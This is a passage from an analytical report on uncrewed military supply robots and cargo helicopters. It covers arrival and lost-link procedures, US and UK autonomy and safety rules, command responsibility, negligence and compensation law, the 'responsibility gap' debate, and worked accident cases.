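Someone at the destination knows things that the operator and the software can't easily find out, such as a change in the wind, enemy drones overhead, or that the position has moved 200 metres since the order. Before each arrival, that person should at least be able to tell the vehicle to come, wait or go back. The vehicle also needs instructions for what to do if nobody answers. A ground robot is safer waiting at the last covered point than treating silence as permission to proceed, because the enemy may have taken the position. A helicopter low on fuel can't wait for long and should leave.

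But reporting can endanger the person who does it. Wright (2026), in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*, records Colonel Ryan Bell's account of a US training battle in Louisiana in April 2026. His brigade located the opposing force's robot drop-off points from their radio emissions. His companies escaped detection partly by switching off their radios, sometimes for up to eight hours.

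A supply robot that streams video all the way to such a company could reveal the company's position to the enemy and undo that work. The company could ask for the robot to stop a kilometre short, then either have it drive the last stretch without transmitting or send soldiers to collect the load. Driving without transmitting requires software that can finish the trip on its own, while collecting the load puts soldiers back on the exposed ground. If the robot comes all the way, a soldier can guide it in without a radio, for example with an infrared light that its camera recognises. The light needs to be on for only a few seconds, but an enemy drone with a night camera may see it.

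## Rules for unarmed vehicles and responsibility for harm

The US military's main policy on autonomy does not cover supply vehicles. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins, and three to approve them again before troops receive them. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, however much of the driving or flying their software does, so a self-driving truck with 15 tonnes of cargo needs no such approval even though it can kill someone on the road.

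The exclusion fits the directive's purpose, which is to stop weapons from attacking unintended targets. A road accident is a different kind of harm. But rules on how supply vehicles are controlled, and on who is responsible when one injures someone, must therefore come from elsewhere.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the defence secretary to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. The instruction is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's use of AI. The Department of War's official list of policies, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version on 13 August, and no new version seems to have become public by early December. The department may have issued one without publishing it, but the latest public text still excludes unarmed platforms.

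The debate over the update has mostly been about weapons. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks of a version that shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in Trump's memorandum. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. This could unintentionally affect some supply robots, because a cargo robot whose camera feeds such software might count as part of a weapon system even if it carries only supplies.

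Other parts of NSPM-11 cover all military AI, armed or not. Systems must be controllable by design, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A supervised robot can easily meet that requirement, but it is harder for one that finishes its delivery out of contact, because nobody can monitor or correct it during the outage. Its makers could still argue that it is controllable whenever the link works. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but that clause concerns free speech, bias, surveillance and privacy, and it gives an injured person no right to sue.

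A draft defence bill in Congress would write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the repository included unarmed vehicles, it could collect the failure data missing from Ukraine's published mission counts. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that the House and Senate were still negotiating and the bill would expire if they didn't finish by 3 January 2027.

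Army leadership ordered units in October to speed up work on autonomous systems, including watercraft for resupply by the 2028 financial year, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

### The rules that do cover supply vehicles

Aircraft face the strictest requirements. A US military aircraft, crewed or uncrewed, may not fly until its service judges it airworthy. The Navy and Marine Corps call their approval a flight clearance, and the AACUS helicopter, as programmed, would not have received one.

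Ground robots do not need an equivalent of a flight clearance, but the Army's test command must issue a safety release before soldiers handle new equipment in a trial. The release lists the known hazards and sets limits, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from people.

Engineers assess those hazards under a system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which rates risk by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. The higher the risk, the more senior the official who has to accept it. Suppose a robot model kills a bystander once in 10,000 missions, and each robot lasts 15 missions. The chance of a death over one robot's life is 0.15 percent. The standard's suggested scale classes that probability as "occasional", which for a death means a high risk that only the service's acquisition chief can accept. If enemy drones cut the robot's life to four missions, the chance falls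 to 0.04 percent. That probability is classed as "remote", so a less senior official can accept the risk, even though each mission is just as dangerous to bystanders. For short-lived robots, an army should therefore measure the risk per mission or across the whole fleet.

The same standard also sorts software by whether anyone or anything can intervene before an accident. If a failure could kill someone and nobody and nothing could intervene in time, engineers have to check the software most thoroughly, down to the code. This requirement covers software that drives a vehicle unsupervised, even if the vehicle is unarmed.

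General AI policies are broader but weaker. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles require, among other things, that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A 2021 memo added six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the audit agency GAO surveyed officials working on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously once troops had it. The division that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The projects were mainly for targeting, surveillance and tactical decisions, so the survey doesn't show how well supply programmes follow the tenets. But the memo is a weak safeguard for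 supply trucks if teams follow it unevenly even for such sensitive systems.

A newer instruction on software may be more useful after an accident. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026 developers have been fully accountable for code that AI writes or changes. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. Investigators could then find out whether a robot that failed to brake was running recently changed software.

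The United Kingdom's main military AI policy is JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI. It applies to AI throughout British defence, whether or not a weapon is involved, so it covers self-driving supply robots, unlike the main US policy on autonomy. Defence organisations have to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and project teams have to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life.

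### When the same chassis carries a machine gun

Many ground robots can carry either cargo or a gun. Once soldiers fit a gun to an American robot, Directive 3000.09 applies to it, even if a person steers and fires remotely. Designers then have to show that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and that the system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Whether senior officials also have to approve the robot depends mainly on how it selects targets:

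| Robot | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo robot that drives itself | No | No |
| Robot with a gun whose operator selects every target | Yes | No |
| Robot with a gun that shoots down drones to protect the robot, while an operator supervises | Yes | No |
| Robot with a gun that selects and shoots at people by itself | Yes | Yes, before development and before fielding |

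An armed robot and an unarmed one could use identical driving software and cross the same mud under the same jamming, but only the armed one has to pass the directive's tests. The Pentagon could extend those tests to unarmed vehicles without requiring three senior officials to approve every cargo robot.

The directive doesn't require continuous control even for weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The directive can therefore allow less live control of weapons than some Ukrainian commanders want for robots that carry ammunition.

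A robot's category can also change after approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A unit workshop might mount a gun on a supply robot in an afternoon. A crew that loads a cargo robot with explosives and drives it into a bunker is also using it as a weapon.

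Ukraine and the United Kingdom are not subject to the US directive, but both are parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war. Article 36 of the treaty requires them to check whether a new weapon is lawful, but a plain cargo vehicle does not need that check.

### Command responsibility and command accountability

Command responsibility is a criminal law doctrine that makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I sets out commanders' duties, including preventing breaches of the law of war and reporting or punishing those that occur. Article 86 deals with commanders who fail to act. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, contains a similar rule for crimes the court can try.

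| Element | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute | If a cargo robot malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An underlying offence | A breach of the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol | Genocide, a crime against humanity or a war crime | A software error is not a crime |
| A subordinate who committed it | A subordinate of the commander | Forces under the commander's effective control | A robot is equipment and can't commit an offence |
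| The commander's knowledge | Knew, or had information that should have revealed the breach | Knew or should have known | There was no crime to know about |
| A failure to act | Didn't take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it | Didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures | The commander could have grounded the robot, but nobody can prosecute it |

The Rome Statute also requires that the crimes result from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. A malfunction would fail the test for command responsibility even without this requirement, because it involves neither a crime nor a subordinate who could commit one.

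The doctrine can still apply to the people around a supply vehicle. If an operator deliberately drives a robot into civilians and the commander knowingly lets it happen, the operator is the subordinate and the robot is only the means. A commander who orders such an attack is directly liable. The boundaries are less clear for autonomous weapons. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks and breaks the law, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible.

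Jurisdiction creates further limits. The United States belongs to neither treaty, although it accepts command responsibility as part of the customary law of war. Ukraine belongs to both, but when it joined the Rome Statute it declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals.

Command accountability is a commander's wider duty within the armed forces to answer for what the unit and its equipment do. A commander can be held accountable without having committed a crime, and the penalty may be a reprimand or the loss of command. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore after its crew became confused about which station controlled the steering and engines. Ten sailors died. The admiral in charge of the fleet was not aboard, but the Navy dismissed him after this and other accidents in the fleet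 that year. A commander whose supply robots repeatedly hit people could also lose command, even if no one showed that the commander had broken the law.

### Negligence, investigations and compensation

Personal negligence can lead to a criminal conviction even when command responsibility doesn't apply. The McCain's captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, and so did a chief petty officer who was responsible for training sailors on the ship's touch-screen controls. To prove dereliction under US military law, a prosecutor must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it. If someone dies, simple negligence can be enough for a charge of negligent homicide. British and Ukrainian military law also punish the negligent performance of duties.

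Proving these offences requires knowing what the duty was. If an order requires an operator to check each robot's video every two minutes, an investigator can establish whether the operator did so. If no rule states how closely one person must watch five robots, neglect is much harder to prove, so a lack of rules for supply vehicles makes it harder to assign responsibility after an accident.

The US military runs two kinds of accident investigation. Safety investigators want to prevent similar accidents, so they can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders can't use that testimony to punish anyone. A separate legal or command investigation can recommend discipline. The size of the inquiry depends partly on the cost of the damage. Under thresholds introduced in 2019, losses above $2.5 million belong to the most serious class, and losses below $25,000 are too small for any of the four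 main classes unless someone is hurt. The K-MAX that crashed was worth $11.1 million, while one Ukrainian platoon's robots cost an average of $9,700. If the US Army bought robots that cheap, it could lose hundreds to the same software fault without a major investigation into any of the losses.

A country can be responsible even if no individual is. Under the International Law Commission's articles of 2001, conduct by a country's armed forces counts as conduct by the country, and it is wrongful if it breaches an international obligation. For supply runs, the most relevant obligation is in article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires constant care to spare civilians during military operations. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol interprets "operations" to include troop movements connected with combat. An army that sends robots through a crowded village without testing whether they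 detect people probably breaches this duty, but there may be no breach if a well-tested robot fails on a carefully chosen route.

Injured civilians usually can't enforce that obligation, but they may be able to claim compensation from the army without going to court. The US Foreign Claims Act allows the military to pay up to $100,000 for many kinds of harm abroad, but it generally excludes harm from combat. An exception covers accidents and malfunctions of military aircraft on the way to or from a combat mission, but there is no similar exception for ground vehicles. If officials treated a supply run as part of combat, a villager injured by a malfunctioning cargo helicopter might qualify for compensation, while one injured by a malfunctioning ground vehicle might not.

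Lawsuits face more obstacles. The US government hasn't consented to claims in its own courts over combatant activities in wartime or over injuries that occur in foreign countries. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), American service members have generally been unable to sue the government for injuries connected with their service. British law is more open to such claims. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court allowed soldiers and their families to pursue claims over equipment and training in Iraq. A British soldier wounded by a badly designed evacuation robot might therefore have a claim where an American soldier would not.

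Manufacturers have some protection too. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after a crash in 1983. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government didn't.

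That defence may be weaker for self-driving software. If the Army specifies only that a robot must avoid people, and the company decides how it detects them, the Army hasn't approved a precise design for the part that failed. A company that received reports of missed pedestrians and didn't pass them on to the Army would also fail the disclosure condition. The law is less settled on protection for contractors who supply operators instead of equipment.

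### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that autonomous machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias (2004) introduced the term "responsibility gap" for this problem in machines that learn. In his account, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on experience that its makers and users didn't choose, so they lose some control and therefore some responsibility, which the machine can't take on.

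Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He argues that a programmer who warned the army that a weapon was unpredictable isn't to blame when it does something unexpected. It would be unfair to blame a commander for targets the machine chose, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that it must be possible to hold someone responsible for deaths in war, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

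The argument is weaker for most current supply vehicles. The K-MAX flew to programmed coordinates, and the Lava regiment's robot follows a route that people have scanned and approved. Their software can make mistakes, but people can foresee where and how many of these might happen. A robot that keeps learning in service is closer to what Matthias had in mind. Sparrow's argument also concerns a machine that chooses whom to kill, which a cargo robot doesn't do.

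One reply is that commanders don't have to foresee the exact accident to be responsible for it. A person who releases an untrained dog in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is still to blame. In the same way, a commander who knows that a robot often misses people at dusk is responsible for sending it through a village at that time. But commanders aren't guilty of every accident. Blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable, since even a commander who sends a well-tested robot along a sensible route can foresee that it might hurt someone one day, as any truck might.

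Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) developed that idea for autonomous weapons by comparing them with other engineered products. Regulators set a tolerable failure rate, and engineers have to meet it. Someone is to blame for a failure only if the regulators tolerated too much or the engineers didn't meet the standard. The comparison is imperfect because the people who use a bridge benefit from it, whereas a villager may gain nothing from a supply robot and had no say in what the army would tolerate. A fair standard would therefore protect bystanders more strictly than the soldiers the robot supplies.

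Marcus Schulzke (2013) replied to Sparrow that responsibility can be shared, because commanders and developers each set some of the limits on a machine's actions. Another option is to compensate victims without requiring proof of fault. This would help the injured villager at once, but it wouldn't explain the accident or prevent the next one, so an army would still need to investigate.

### Three cases

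The size of any gap depends on who could have foreseen and prevented the harm. In each of these invented cases, that changes with the way people control the vehicle:

| Harm | A person controls the vehicle throughout | One person supervises several | The vehicle can finish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot hits a civilian on an approved route | The officer who set the speed, or the operator if the civilian was visible in time | The developers and testers of the braking software, and the officer who decided how many robots to assign | The commander who approved the route, and the officials who certified the software |
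| A robot delivers ammunition to the enemy | The headquarters that knew the position had fallen, or the operator if the video showed it | The same headquarters, or the supervisor if a warning arrived in time | Whoever wrote an order with no check on arrival |
| A casualty dies aboard after the link fails | Whoever sent him on a robot that stops when its link fails | Whoever chose the lost-link behaviour | The commander who decided that he should ride, or the developers if the software failed |

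In the first case, suppose the robot is travelling at 10 km/h when a woman steps out from behind a wall 4 metres ahead. With the delay, reaction time and brakes assumed earlier, a remote driver needs 6.1 metres to stop, so even an attentive driver would hit her. To stop in time, the robot would have to be travelling at about 7 km/h or less. If an officer ordered 10 km/h past those houses, the driver's name would appear in the log, but the officer's order would be the reason the driver could not stop in time.

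If a sensor on the robot triggered the brakes within 0.2 seconds, the robot would stop in 2.5 metres. A supervisor watching five screens could contribute almost nothing, and responsibility would shift to the people who built and tested the sensor. If testers had certified the sensor only for open country and the commander sent the robot past houses, the commander would be to blame. If the certificate covered villages, investigators should ask what miss rate the testers found and who accepted it.

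Delivering ammunition to the enemy may not breach the law of war, because the likely victims are the army's own soldiers. If a position falls 20 minutes before a resupply robot arrives, headquarters has that long to warn an operator who is in constant control of the robot. The operator can also stop the robot outside the position and ask the soldiers there to identify themselves. A supervisor who is busy with another vehicle may let the delivery go ahead by default. If the communications link is down, nobody can send the robot new instructions.

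The commander couldn't have known at departure that this position would fall, but front-line positions fall often enough that the order should allow for it. The crew could, for example, lock the cargo and have the soldiers at the position enter a code. A prisoner might reveal the code, so the lock would reduce the danger but not remove it. An officer who sent a robot with no such check should have to answer for that decision, probably through military discipline or command accountability.

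The casualty's death is the easiest of the three cases to judge unfairly. Suppose the link fails for 90 minutes, the robot stops as programmed and the soldier bleeds to death. The operator could do nothing during the outage. The decisions that mattered came earlier, when someone chose a robot with only one link, left its instruction to stop unchanged and put a bleeding soldier on it. If the software keeps the robot moving instead and it tips into a ditch, investigators also have to ask whether anyone had certified it to carry passengers or only cargo.

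Even so, sending him may have been right. Using the earlier figures for a soldier with internal bleeding, 20 of every 100 such patients would die because of the ride, and 60 would die if they stayed. A commander who always chose the robot would save 40 more people per hundred but would have to explain 20 deaths aboard. An investigator who considered only those 20 deaths might encourage the next commander to leave the wounded in the dugout, where their deaths would not prompt questions about the use of robots. The inquiry should therefore compare the ride with the alternatives the commander had at the time, so someone needs to record those alternatives before departure.

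### What a named operator changes

Naming an operator doesn't always make responsibility clearer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its software was driving. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking during self-driving. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but decided not to charge the company. Blaming the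 driver was fair because she had neglected a clear duty, but the criminal case did not address Uber's decisions on braking and supervision.

The K-MAX crews in Afghanistan had a more complicated division of authority. A Marine lieutenant commanded the contractors who operated the helicopter and was accountable for the mission, but the contractors' employer hired them and could dismiss them. A lieutenant normally has no power to change a contract, so if the operators were poorly prepared, the lieutenant could refuse to fly but couldn't easily replace them. US military law has covered contractors in such operations since 2006, although prosecutions are very rare.

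The pilots in the 2013 crash reacted too slowly to a tailwind, but the people at the landing zone and the software's designers could also have helped prevent the accident. An officer in the lieutenant's position could have helped too, by insisting on a new weather report before the approach. If an inquiry had blamed only the pilots, the next crew would have flown with the same software and the same gaps in communication.

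Naming an operator makes responsibility clearer if that person had the information to recognise the problem, enough time to act and controls that worked. If any of these was missing, naming the operator mainly gives investigators someone to blame. Armies can check this before a mission by recording who approved the route and speed, who chose the lost-link behaviour, who accepted the remaining risk and how many vehicles each supervisor has. An officer who assigns ten vehicles to one supervisor would then have to sign for that number. For a contractor crew, the record should also show who can ground the aircraft and who can remove an operator.
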